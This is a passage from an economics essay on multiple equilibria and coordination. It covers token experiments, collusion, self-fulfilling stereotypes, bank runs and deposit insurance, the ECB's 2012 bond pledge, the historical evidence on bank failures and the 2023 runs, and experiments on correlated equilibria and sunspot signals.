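Producers accepted about as many offers with tokens as without, but they produced roughly three times as much with tokens. In the sessions with tokens, more than 95 percent of accepted offers included some. Both conditions fell far short of the best outcome, mainly because producers refused about half of the offers.

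One weakness of this comparison is that the groups without tokens had a different kind of central meeting, in which they could contribute to a common good. Duffy and Puzzello therefore ran further sessions with groups of 14, in which both conditions had the same kind of market and people could bargain for up to three rounds. The difference became larger. Groups with tokens achieved 52 percent of the possible gain, compared with 20 percent for groups without them.

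A version of the Markov rule that allowed tokens would have left these groups hardly any worse off. In theory it excludes an equilibrium about 5 percent better than the monetary one, but none of the groups came close to either. The pairs in Camera and colleagues' experiment had more to lose from the rule. They helped each other 71 percent of the time without tokens, although the Markov rule predicts no help at all, and tokens made them cooperate less.

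The rule is also an inaccurate description of how people behave. In Duffy and Puzzello's original sessions without tokens, producers who had already refused an offer, or had their own offer refused, were less likely to accept the next one, which is consistent with retaliation. In the sessions with tokens, past refusals had no detectable effect.

### Collusion, costly customs and stereotypes

Reacting to the past cannot make the two players in the prisoner's dilemma worse off than under the Markov rule, because each can secure at least 1 a round by always defecting. But it can harm other people, such as customers. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and customers buy $10 - p$ units at price $p$. The price falls to zero if the firms compete in a single round, whereas they earn 12.5 each if both charge 5. A firm that slightly undercuts the other earns almost 25 once, and nothing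 afterwards if the other responds by competing forever. The high price is therefore an equilibrium for $\delta \ge 0.5$, the same condition as for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Collusion earns the firms a combined 25 a round and costs their customers 37.5. The firms' trust in each other counts as a benefit only if one ignores the customers. The Markov rule would protect the customers at the firms' expense, so neither outcome Pareto dominates the other.

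A convention can also harm everyone who follows it. In the earlier game, two people get 3 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. Suppose a custom requires each of them to waste 1 unit every round, and both switch to B for ever if either fails to do so. Each person gets 2 a round by following the custom. Someone who breaks it gets 3 once and then 1 a round, which is no better if $\delta \ge 0.5$. Both would prefer to choose A without the custom. The Markov rule excludes the custom and allows them to do this, but it also allows them to choose B for ever, which gives each of them only 1 a round.

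Exchanging favours can become a harmful convention. Kranton's *Reciprocal Exchange* studies how it interacts with a market that uses money. When more people trade favours, trading partners are harder to find in the market. Losing someone's favours then does more harm, which makes the exchange easier to enforce, so people may continue it even when the market would serve everyone better. Conversely, a busy market can destroy a valuable exchange of favours by making it easy to leave a relationship.

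Expectations can also trap a group that has done nothing to deserve distrust. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) studied employers who cannot directly observe whether a worker has acquired a skill. The following example shows how a stereotype can confirm itself. A test conclusively identifies 20 percent of skilled workers as skilled and 60 percent of unskilled workers as unskilled, and gives an unclear result for everyone else. A good job is worth 10 to any worker, and employers give it to workers with unclear results only if at least half of those workers are skilled. Acquiring the skill costs 1 for 20 percent of workers, 4 for 50 percent and 8 for the remaining 30 percent.

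| | Employers trust the group | Employers distrust the group |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker's chance of a good job | 100% | 20% |
| Unskilled worker's chance of a good job | 40% | 0% |
| Gain from acquiring the skill | 6 | 2 |
| Workers who acquire it | 70% | 20% |
| Skilled share of those with unclear results | 82% | 33% |

Employers' beliefs about the group are correct in both columns, but all the workers would be better off in the first. Two groups with identical abilities and costs can end up in different columns merely because employers can tell them apart.

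The effect of a rule against using such irrelevant labels depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the groups are equally large and employers can no longer tell them apart, 62 percent of people with unclear results are skilled at first. Employers then trust everyone, which gives the distrusted group a reason to catch up. But if the trusted group makes up less than about 27 percent of workers, fewer than half of the people with unclear results are skilled. Employers then distrust everyone, so the trusted group loses its advantage and the other group gains nothing.

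Coate and Loury found a similar ambiguity in affirmative action. Requiring employers to give good jobs to both groups at the same rate can eliminate the stereotype that one group is less skilled. But it can also lead employers to lower their standard for that group so far that its members have little reason to acquire the skill, which keeps the stereotype true.

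## Confidence that prevents bank runs and debt crises

A bank deposit, like a banknote, is safer if other people trust it. Banks make long-term loans but let depositors withdraw at any time, so no bank can pay everyone at once. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that this arrangement can make depositors better off but also exposes them to runs that happen only because people expect them.

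Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example. Each of 100 people invests 1 unit in an asset that pays 1 if they cash it in early and 2 if they wait. Twenty-five of them will need cash early, but nobody knows in advance who. The other 75, the patient ones, can wait. Consuming $c$ gives utility $U(c) = 1 - 1/c$.

People who hold the asset themselves get 1 if they need cash early and 2 otherwise. A bank can instead collect all 100 units and offer each depositor a choice between 1.28 early and 1.813 late. It cashes in 32 units to pay the 25 people who need money early. The remaining 68 units grow to 136, which is 1.813 for each of the other 75. Expected utility is higher with the bank:

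$$\tfrac14 U(1) + \tfrac34 U(2) = 0.375, \qquad \tfrac14 U(1.28) + \tfrac34 U(1.813) = 0.391.$$

The average payoff is lower with the bank, at 1.68 instead of 1.75. Depositors accept this because the bank insures them against needing cash at a bad time. They can't buy this insurance directly, because nobody else can verify whether they need the cash.

If only the 25 withdraw early, a patient depositor prefers to wait, because waiting pays 1.813 and withdrawing pays 1.28. But if patient depositors expect everyone to withdraw, they will try to withdraw too. The bank's assets are worth 100 early, which is enough to pay 1.28 to only 78 people. The other 22 get nothing, and so does anyone who waits. Patient depositors will therefore wait if they expect fewer than about 56 withdrawals and run if they expect more.

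The run and the calm outcome have the same fundamentals and differ only in expectations. In both, the asset pays the same, the same 25 people need cash, and the bank offers the same contract. The run is also worse than having no bank, because people who hold the asset themselves are sure of at least 1 unit, whereas depositors in a run receive 1 unit on average and may receive nothing.

### What a rule against sunspots would remove

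The three fundamentals-only rules don't distinguish between these outcomes, because neither outcome needs an extra variable or contains a bubble, and no other equilibrium is close to either.

A sunspot could make depositors switch between the two. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might run after any event that everyone observes, such as a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". People will still use the bank if the chance of a run is small enough. In Diamond's example, getting nothing is infinitely bad, so nobody would risk their entire wealth. But suppose that the bank shares its assets equally if everybody withdraws. Each person then gets 1 unit in a run, for a utility of 0, and the bank is worth having as long as the probability $s$ of a run satisfies

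$$(1-s) \times 0.391 \ge 0.375, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s \le 4.1\%.$$

A rule against sunspots removes this random switching but leaves two possible outcomes. People get 0.391 if they are certain that there will be no run, and 0.375 if they are certain that there will be one, because then nobody deposits anything. With a 1 percent chance of a run, they get 0.387. Removing the sunspot therefore helps people only if they end up confident in the bank, and leaves them worse off if they end up without a bank.

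### Contracts that make runs impossible

The bank could prevent runs by promising less. If it pays 1 early and 2 late, it can always keep its promises, so nobody has a reason to run. But depositors could get the same by holding the asset themselves, so expected utility falls back to 0.375. Diamond and Dybvig proved that every simple deposit contract of this kind that rules out runs also provides no insurance.

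A bank can do better by adding a limit on withdrawals. If it stops paying after 25 people have withdrawn, 68 units of the asset stay invested however many people are waiting in line, and everyone who waits is sure to get 1.813. Patient depositors then have no reason to run, so the bank never turns away anyone who needs cash. A limit as high as 56 withdrawals would also work, because those who waited would still receive slightly more than 1.28.

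This solution depends on knowing how many people will need cash. If 40 people need it and the bank stops paying after 25, the other 15 get nothing when they need it. Diamond and Dybvig proved that when the number is uncertain and the bank has to pay people as they arrive, no contract can provide the best possible insurance. Before deposit insurance existed, banks in the United States often suspended withdrawals, and people disliked this enough to press for reform.

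Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, asked whether the best contract would still allow runs if the bank could adjust each payment to the number of people who had already withdrawn. In their main example, two depositors have 3 units each, and each has an even chance of needing cash early. Money left in the bank grows by 5 percent. People who need cash early value it very highly, so the bank wants to pay the first person who withdraws as much as possible. Under the best contract, the first gets 3.148 and the second gets 2.852.

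Suppose a patient depositor expects the other to withdraw. If the patient depositor withdraws too, they have an even chance of being first or second in line, for an average of 3 units. If they wait, they get 2.852 plus 5 percent, or 2.995. Withdrawing is slightly better, so a run is an equilibrium. The bank can prevent it by paying the first person 3.146 instead of 3.148, which leaves just enough to make waiting worthwhile.

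| | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Best contract, if there is no run | 0.27396 |
| Best contract, if there is a run | 0.00519 |
| Best contract that rules out runs | 0.27158 |
| No bank | 0.06684 |

If a sunspot sets off a run with probability $s$ whenever a run is possible, the two contracts are equally good when

$$(1-s) \times 0.27396 + s \times 0.00519 = 0.27158.$$

The bank should accept the risk of a run if the probability is below about 0.9 percent and change the contract if it is higher.

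Two rules that are easy to confuse have different effects here. Stopping people from acting on the sunspot would not hurt depositors, because they would keep the better contract and never have a run. But banning every contract under which a sunspot might matter would force the bank to use the safer contract, which makes depositors worse off if runs are rare enough.

But the loss in this example is very small. The safer contract preserves about 99 percent of what people gain from having a bank, whereas in Diamond's example a simple deposit contract that rules out runs preserves none of it. The results differ because Peck and Shell's bank can pay the second person less than the first.

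Their result also requires that the number of people who need cash be uncertain, and that those people need it badly. Running must be more tempting when others run than when they wait, which Peck and Shell found most likely if people are not very risk-averse. When they double risk aversion in the example, the best contract no longer allows a run. Runs do not occur either in an earlier model by Edward Green and Ping Lin, in which depositors know roughly where they are in line. Peck and Shell also assumed that the chance of a run does not depend on how much people gain by joining it. They acknowledged that people might run less often when the gain is as tiny as it is here, which would make the riskier contract more attractive.

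### Panics that depend on fundamentals

Models with two equilibria do not determine how likely a bank run is. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, solved this problem by changing what depositors know. In their model, the asset pays off late with a probability that depends on the state of the economy, and otherwise pays nothing. Each depositor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of that state and does not see anyone else's.

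If the economy is in a very bad state, patient depositors withdraw whatever the others do. If it is in an extremely good state, the asset pays well even when the bank cashes it in early, so they wait whatever the others do. These two extremes, however unlikely, determine what people do in between. A depositor whose estimate of the economy's state is just above the level at which everyone withdraws regardless knows that many others probably have slightly lower estimates and will withdraw, so it is best to withdraw too. Someone with a slightly higher estimate then has the same reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from the good extreme. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, below which patient depositors withdraw and above which they wait.

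If the private errors are very small, a depositor exactly at the cutoff thinks that any share $n$ of withdrawals, from the share $\lambda$ who need cash up to everyone, is equally likely. That depositor is indifferent between waiting and withdrawing:

$$p^*\int_{\lambda}^{1/r} u\!\left(\frac{1-nr}{1-n}R\right)dn = \int_{\lambda}^{1/r} u(r)\,dn + \int_{1/r}^{1}\frac{u(r)}{nr}\,dn.$$

In this equation, $r$ is the early payment, $R$ is what the asset pays late if it succeeds, and $p^*$ is the probability of success at the cutoff. The left side is the value of waiting, which is zero once more than a share $1/r$ withdraws, because the bank then has nothing left. The right side is the value of withdrawing. Each person who withdraws gets $r$ for certain if the bank can pay everyone in line, and otherwise has a $1/(nr)$ chance of being paid.

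The table applies this formula to Diamond's numbers, with $\lambda = 1/4$ and $R = 2$. To keep the utility of getting nothing finite, it adds 1 to Diamond's utility function and replaces the part below 1 unit with a straight line down to 0.

| Early payment | A patient depositor withdraws even if the other patient ones wait | Everyone actually withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | If success is less than 66.7% likely | If success is less than 66.7% likely |
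| 1.05 | Less than 70.2% | Less than 81.1% |
| 1.10 | Less than 73.6% | Less than 94.9% |
| 1.28 | Less than 84.1% | Always, except at the good extreme |

Suppose the bank pays 1.05 early and the asset has an 80 percent chance of success. If all the patient depositors waited, each would have an expected utility of 1.19, more than the 1.05 they would get by withdrawing. Yet they all withdraw, because each fears that the others will. Average utility, including the people who need cash, is 1.00 in the run and would have been 1.16 without it. Goldstein and Pauzner call such runs panics, even though fundamentals completely determine when they happen.

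An outcome can therefore depend only on fundamentals and still be inefficient. Every fundamentals-only rule keeps this equilibrium because there is no other, so the rules do not cause the loss. With an 80 percent chance of success, waiting is no longer an equilibrium that a rule could discard. It would become one again if everyone saw the same public figure for the state of the economy, but then the run would also be one, as in Diamond's example.

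The early payment of 1.28, which is best if nobody ever panics, would be disastrous here. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that the bank should pay less than 1.28 but more than 1 if cashing in the asset early is seldom efficient. If it pays exactly 1, people run only when cashing in the asset is best for everyone, but the bank provides no insurance. The best deposit contract therefore allows some panics, much as Peck and Shell's best contract allows some sunspot runs. Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, objected that the simple deposit contract is the best contract in this model only if an extra unit is not too valuable to someone who has nothing, and that the best contract might not allow runs at all.

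### A promise to pay every depositor

Deposit insurance can prevent runs without giving up the benefits of banking. In Diamond's example, the government promises 1.28 to everyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to everyone who waits. The bank cannot pay 1.28 to all 100 people, because that would take 128 units and it has only 100. The government can make up the difference because, unlike the bank, it can tax people after seeing how many withdrew.

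Diamond and Dybvig describe a tax that prevents bank runs. The government charges it only if more than 25 people withdraw. It then takes 0.28 units from each of them and puts the money it does not need back into the bank. Those who withdrew keep 1 unit, while those who waited get 2. A patient depositor therefore does better by waiting, whatever the others do. Nobody runs, so the government never collects the tax, just as it never collects the employment tax that keeps work constant in Christiano and Harrison's model.

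The tax also works when the number of people who need cash is uncertain. If 40 people need it, the best possible insurance gives each of them 1.21 and each of the others 1.72. The government can achieve this by actually collecting a tax of about 0.07 on each early withdrawal. A bank that stopped paying after 25 withdrawals would instead turn away 15 people who need cash. Diamond and Dybvig warned that their result may be too strong, because the damage from a real tax might outweigh the benefit.

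Deposit insurance changes which outcomes are equilibria. Policy counts as a fundamental, so once the government has promised to insure deposits, fundamentals alone lead to the outcome without a run. A fundamentals-only rule would then discard no better outcome, although it could not have selected the outcome without a run before the government made its promise.

The promise has to be credible. A private insurer would need large reserves to convince depositors that it could pay them all, while a government can rely on its power to tax. Diamond and Dybvig thought that a deposit insurance law is also more credible than a central bank that decides case by case whether to lend to troubled banks, because depositors may run if they doubt that the central bank will help. Diamond and Dybvig argued that this happened in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little.

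The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the losses. Suppose a bank holds 100 units of insured deposits. It can make safe loans that pay 105, which leaves 5 for its owners, or risky loans that pay 130 or 70 with equal probability. The risky loans pay only 100 on average, but the owners keep 30 if the loans succeed and lose nothing if they fail, for an average of 15. The insurer pays 30 half the time. Unlike uninsured depositors, insured depositors have no reason to withdraw if they notice the risk.

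Diamond and Dybvig left this problem out of their model by assuming the asset is riskless. They expected insurance to remain worthwhile with risky assets, but only alongside bank regulation. They also warned that rescuing banks only when many fail together would give every bank a reason to take the same risks as the others, for example by financing long-term assets with short-term deposits. Goldstein and Pauzner added that banks with insured deposits bear only part of the cost of a run, so they may promise too much to people who withdraw early.

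### The European Central Bank's pledge in 2012

A government that has to keep renewing its debt can face something like a bank run. Diamond and Dybvig described how this happens to companies, where a lender who expects the other lenders to stop lending may stop too, even if the company could repay everyone who stayed. For governments, the fear of default also raises the interest they pay, which makes default more likely.

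Suppose a government needs to borrow 100 for a year. In a normal year it can raise up to 120 to repay its debt. In a bad year, which has a 10 percent probability, it can raise only 105. Lenders want an average return of 2 percent, and if the government defaults, they get back half of what they lent.

If lenders expect the government to repay in every case, they charge 2 percent. It then owes 102, which it can pay even in a bad year. If they expect a default in a bad year, they charge 7.8 percent, because

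$$0.9 \times 1.078 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.02.$$

The government now owes 107.8, which it cannot pay in a bad year, so lenders were right to worry. Taxpayers are better off with the lower interest rate, and lenders earn the same on average at either rate. The fundamentals are the same at both rates, as they are in the two outcomes of Diamond's bank.

Now suppose the central bank promises to buy the government's bonds whenever their yield rises above 4 percent. The government will never owe more than 104, so it can always repay. Private lenders then have no reason to demand more than 2 percent, and the central bank does not have to buy anything.

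The European Central Bank (ECB) made a promise of this kind during the euro area's debt crisis. Its president, Mario Draghi, said in July 2012 that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September it announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme that let it buy short-term bonds, with no preset limit, from governments that accepted conditions on their economic policies. The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme.

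Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* that the announcements lowered yields on two-year Italian and Spanish government bonds by about 2 percentage points. German and French yields of the same maturity did not change.

But a fall in yields doesn't prove that the crisis was self-fulfilling. If the government in the example could raise only 95 in a bad year, it would default then at any interest rate, and 7.8 percent would be a fair price for the risk. A promise to buy at 4 percent would still lower the yield, but only because the central bank would take over the risk. At 4 percent, lenders would lose 1.4 percent on average, so they would leave the bonds to the central bank.

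The two cases differ in how much the central bank has to buy. The ECB bought nothing under the programme, which is some evidence that fear had raised the yields. But it isn't conclusive, because investors may have expected the ECB to buy bonds if the crisis came back, and that expectation alone could lower yields.

If a crisis is self-fulfilling, the central bank's promise to buy bonds can help the borrowing country at no cost to others. If the government can't repay, the promise shifts losses to the central bank and ultimately to taxpayers, including those in other countries. The promise could also encourage governments to borrow too much. The ECB set conditions to limit this moral hazard, but they left some doubt about whether it would buy the bonds.

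### How often runs destroy solvent banks

Economists are similarly unsure whether fear or fundamentals caused a given banking crisis. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that runs brought down many sound banks in the Great Depression. More recent research attributes most bank failures to bad assets.

In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied most commercial banks in the United States from 1863 to 2024. Banks typically had growing losses, shrinking capital and more expensive funding before they failed. Simple figures from their published accounts were enough to predict many of the failures. Failures with runs were common before deposit insurance, but they were also closely related to weak finances.

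This finding counts against runs that strike banks at random, but not against Goldstein and Pauzner's panics, which also happen when fundamentals are weak. To tell whether a failure was caused by panic, we need to know whether the bank would have survived without the run. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash and owes its depositors 90. After paying out its cash, it still owes 70, so it is solvent if its loans will eventually pay at least 70. If closing the bank destroys 20 percent of the value of its loans, a run can be self-fulfilling as long as the loans would have paid less than 87.5, because 80 percent of 87.5 is 70.

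| What the loans would eventually pay | Without a run | If everyone runs |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 70 | The bank fails | The bank fails |
| 70 to 87.5 | The bank survives | The bank fails and the remaining depositors lose money |
| More than 87.5 | The bank survives | Everyone can still be repaid, so a depositor who waits is safe |

The amount that creditors recover after a bank fails can be used to tell which row the bank was in. If the loans would have paid 70, closing the bank reduces that by 20 percent to 56, which is 80 percent of the remaining debt. So if creditors recover less than 80 percent, the bank was insolvent before it closed, provided that the 20 percent estimate is right.

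*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that creditors of failed national banks recovered only 75 percent on average between 1865 and 1934, and 72 percent at banks with large withdrawals just before failure. Runs on solvent banks account for 8 percent of failures before deposit insurance if closing a bank destroys no value, and 22 percent if it destroys 20 percent of the value. Correia and colleagues regard both assumptions as extreme, so the true share is probably in between.

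Government examiners blamed runs even less often. They recorded a cause for more than 2,000 failures, most of them before 1929, and named runs or a lack of cash in fewer than 20. The Depression was partly an exception, because banks then lost more deposits before they failed, and more of them failed than their earlier accounts would have predicted. But their assets were also very poor.

Studies of bank failures leave out banks that survived a run. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934, found by using language models to search old newspapers. Strong banks also had runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but they seldom failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent failed after a run.

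The 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion are the closest match to a sunspot. Such a run might begin when passers-by mistake an ordinary queue for a panic. Only 11 percent of these runs ended in failure, mainly at weak or fraudulent banks, and they had no significant effect on the local economy. This is good evidence that baseless rumours do not commonly destroy healthy banks.

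It is weaker evidence that confidence does not matter, because strong banks often survived when someone restored confidence in them. Owners put in more money, banks borrowed from one another, and local associations of banks examined a troubled member or lent to it. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily, often while examiners checked its books. Diamond and Dybvig's simple model has no such remedies, so it exaggerates how easily a run destroys a solvent bank. But the remedies work by coordinating depositors on the outcome without a run, and more solvent banks might have failed without them.

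Even at banks that survived a run, deposits and loans fell by about 7 percent of the bank's earlier assets and stayed lower for more than four years. The declines were much larger at weak banks than at strong ones.

### The bank runs of 2023

Deposit insurance has made runs much rarer. Failing US banks lost an average of 14 percent of their deposits just before failure in the decades before insurance, and have lost about 2 percent since. But the insurance currently covers only up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the share of deposits above that limit has grown.

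More than 90 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, depositors withdrew over 40 billion dollars on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw another 100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

The bank had also lost heavily on long-term bonds, whose prices fell as interest rates rose. Correia and colleagues note in their review that all the banks that failed that month had large losses of this kind, which pushed them towards insolvency. The runs hit weak banks, as they did in the researchers' historical data.

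Even so, it can be hard to say whether such a bank is insolvent before its depositors leave. Suppose a bank has 95 units of deposits and owns a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent interest a year and repays 100 at the end. If market interest rates rise to 4.5 percent, the bond sells for about 76. If the depositors stay for ten years and accept 1 percent interest, the bank can pay the interest each year and repay them in full at the end. If they leave at once, it has to sell the bond and is about 19 units short. Whether it can repay them depends on whether they stay, much as a banknote is useful only if other people accept it.

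Confidence alone may not save the bank, because some depositors who could get 4.5 percent elsewhere will not accept 1 percent. The example also shows why its depositors' patience is valuable. Many people leave money in an account because it is convenient or because they pay little attention to interest rates. Correia and colleagues think that such inattention often delays runs on weak banks until striking news makes depositors react.

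On 12 March, the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators had also closed, including deposits above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve began lending to banks against the face value of their bonds instead of the lower market price. In the example, a loan of 100 against the bond would let the bank repay everyone without selling it. The bank would still lose money if it paid 4.5 percent interest on the loan while earning 1.5 percent on the bond. A low enough interest rate on the loan would shift that loss to the central bank, but banks that expected such help would have less reason to avoid the risk.

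## Whether people follow an arbitrary signal to a better outcome

A signal can steer people towards a good equilibrium only if they act on it. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann described correlated equilibrium, in which a random device recommends an action to each person. Everyone knows the odds, and each person does best by following their own recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. These recommendations are sunspots because they don't change anyone's options or payoffs, but they can be private, so each person sees only their own.

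The usual example is the game of chicken. Ann and Bob speed towards each other in their cars, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight with probability one third. Swerving then gives an average payoff of $\tfrac23 \times 6 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = 4.67$. Going straight gives the same average, $\tfrac23 \times 7 = 4.67$, so neither driver has a reason to change.

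A public coin toss could choose between the two lopsided equilibria. Both drivers would obey it, and each would get 4.5 on average, slightly less than in the mixed equilibrium.

A mediator who gives private recommendations can do better. Suppose the mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only Ann swerves, or only Bob swerves. The mediator then tells each driver only what that driver should do. If both obey, each gets 5 on average. Ann has no reason to disobey, and the same reasoning applies to Bob:

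- If Ann hears "go straight", Bob must have heard "swerve". Ann gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving.
- If Ann hears "swerve", Bob is equally likely to have heard either message. Ann gets an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by going straight.

A public announcement cannot achieve this. If both drivers heard that both should swerve, each would expect the other to swerve and would go straight. After any public signal, the drivers must play an equilibrium of the original game, so the signal can only select one of its three equilibria. None gives the drivers more than 9.33 in total, so no public signal can give both more than 4.67. Private recommendations work because a driver who hears "swerve" does not know whether the other driver will swerve too.

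The mediator can recommend swerving to both drivers more often, but only up to a point. Let $x$ be the probability that both hear "swerve", with the rest split equally between the lopsided outcomes. If we weight each case by its probability, a driver who hears "swerve" will obey if

$$6x + 2\cdot\frac{1-x}{2} \;\ge\; 7x, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x \le \tfrac12.$$

With $x = \tfrac12$, each driver gets 5.25, the most both can get while each still does best by obeying the signal. If $x$ were higher, a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight, because the other driver would be likely enough to swerve.

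Nothing in the fundamentals distinguishes Ann from Bob. If only fundamentals may affect what they do, they have to behave alike, which leaves the mixed equilibrium. A fundamentals-only rule would therefore exclude the public coin toss, which is slightly worse for both of them than the mixed equilibrium. But it would also exclude the private recommendations, which would give each of them a payoff up to 0.58 higher.

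The economist Faruk Gul objected that Aumann's reasoning assumes people agree on the probabilities. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) explain in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that a neutral mediator can solve this problem by announcing the probabilities in advance. The game theorist Roger Myerson noted that this mediator could be a person or a machine.

### Games that may need a signal to have an equilibrium

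In a quitting game, each player decides at every stage whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit. Business partners who can each dissolve the firm are in roughly this position. The question is whether, for any positive amount, however small, such a game always has an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than that amount by deviating.

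Eilon Solan and Omri Solan proved that it does if all players see a new random number at the start of each stage. In one of the two cases they distinguish, the random numbers select at most one player at each stage who may quit, and does so with only a small probability. The players are willing to wait because they expect at least as much from continuing as from quitting alone. *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive General Quitting Games* (Solan and Solan, 2019) extended the result to some games in which players have several ways to continue.

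Mathematicians have proved that an approximate equilibrium exists without the signal for two or three players, but they do not know whether one always exists for four or more. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) studies a wider class of games, in which payoffs can change over time. It proves that any number of players do not need an outside signal if the game itself keeps producing enough random events that everyone sees, because they can use those events as their signal. In continuous time, however, some three-player games in this class have no approximate equilibrium, even with a public signal.

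Banning sunspots might therefore leave some quitting games without even an approximate equilibrium, although nobody has found such a game. The theorems also concern only whether an equilibrium exists, not whether the players would be better off in it than in some other outcome.

### A signal that everyone reads in the same way

In theory, any random signal can coordinate people, as long as everyone expects the same response to it. But people first have to work out what the signal means to everyone else. Experiments suggest that they follow a signal if its meaning is obvious, following it benefits them, and they trust both the signal and one another.

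*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria, in which people coordinate on an arbitrary signal, using a laboratory market with two equilibria. The signal affected the market only if participants understood its words the same way. Sunspot equilibria always occurred in a call market, where people submit sealed orders and all trades happen at a single price, but only occasionally in a double auction, where people can see one another's bids and offers as they trade. Traders who can see the offers probably have less need of an announcement to guess what others will do.

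Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, tested whether a signal could draw people away from a safe choice. In their experiment, 288 students in Berlin played 80 rounds in groups of six. In each round, two members of a group each chose a whole number from 0 to 100 without communicating. Both then earned

$$200 - \frac{(\text{difference between the numbers})^2}{50}$$

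euro cents, with payment for ten rounds drawn at random. Any matching pair of numbers is an equilibrium, and all of them pay the same. But 50 is the safest choice, because the other person's number can be at most 50 away, so it always earns at least 150. Someone who chooses 0 may earn nothing.

In most versions of the experiment, participants also saw one or two signals, each either 0 or 100, which did not affect payoffs. Two participants' private signals sometimes differed.

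| What each person saw | Average distance from 50 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.8 | 199.2 |
| A private signal, 62.5% likely to match the other person's | 2.5 | 196.7 |
| A private signal, 90.5% likely to match | 17.3 | 188.6 |
| A public signal | 46.7 | 195.4 |
| A public and a private signal | 31.6 | 189.6 |
| Two public signals | 30.5 | 194.7 |

Without a signal, everyone soon chose 50. With one public signal, all six groups came to choose whatever number it showed, although nobody had trained them or recommended that they follow it. With two public signals, people chose the average, which was 50 when the signals disagreed.

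Private signals caused more trouble. When they matched 90.5 percent of the time, two of the six groups came to follow them, even though doing so is not an equilibrium. People lost little by following them, since each earns an average of 181 if both follow their signals, and the best response to someone following their signal earns only 183. But groups took a long time to settle on any strategy, which reduced everyone's payoffs.

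Adding a private signal to a public one made it harder to coordinate. Two people chose the same number, or numbers one apart, 55 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when they saw only the public signal. Of the 12 groups that saw both, five came to follow the public signal and one settled on 50. Two settled on a compromise, choosing 25 when the public signal was 0 and 75 when it was 100. The other four never settled. Fehr and colleagues compare the public signal to a central bank's forecast, which may lose influence when private forecasts compete with it.

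This is strong evidence that people will follow an arbitrary public signal, but not that they gain from it. Since 50 worked just as well, the signals could only divert people from a solution they would have found without them.

### Recommendations that are worth obeying

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow recommendations in a game of chicken with slightly different payoffs. Each driver gets 7 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 9. The mixed equilibrium gives each driver 5.4 on average. A public coin toss between the two equilibria in which only one driver swerves gives each an average of 6, so it is better here.

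Their 192 participants played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The researchers gave the two actions neutral names, announced the odds, and told participants they could ignore the recommendations. Each participant faced one of four sets of odds. The table lists each set by how often both drivers, only one driver or neither driver was advised to swerve. The "expected by chance" column shows how often people's actions would match the recommendations if they ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium.

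| Both / one / neither to swerve | Payoff if everyone obeys | Recommendations followed | Expected by chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| 33% / 67% / 0% | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| 0% / 80% / 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| No recommendations | | | | 5.39 |

The first three sets of odds are correlated equilibria. People followed the recommendations much more often than chance would predict under the two that improve on the mixed equilibrium, but not under the one that makes both players worse off.

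The last set of odds would give the highest payoff if both drivers obeyed, but it is not an equilibrium. Someone who hears "swerve" can be fairly sure that the other driver heard the same, so they would get 8 on average by going straight and only 6.56 by obeying. Participants followed these recommendations no more often than chance would predict. They were evidently not just trying to please the researchers, and the prospect of high payoffs was not enough to make them obey.

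The harmful recommendations failed partly because people doubted one another. If everyone else obeys, a driver who hears "go straight" gets 6 by obeying and 5.67 by swerving. At the rates participants actually obeyed, obeying is worth about 5.36 and swerving about 5.38, so the driver no longer gains by obeying. Duffy and Feltovich also mention a simpler explanation, that the probabilities in the two unsuccessful versions were harder to work out.

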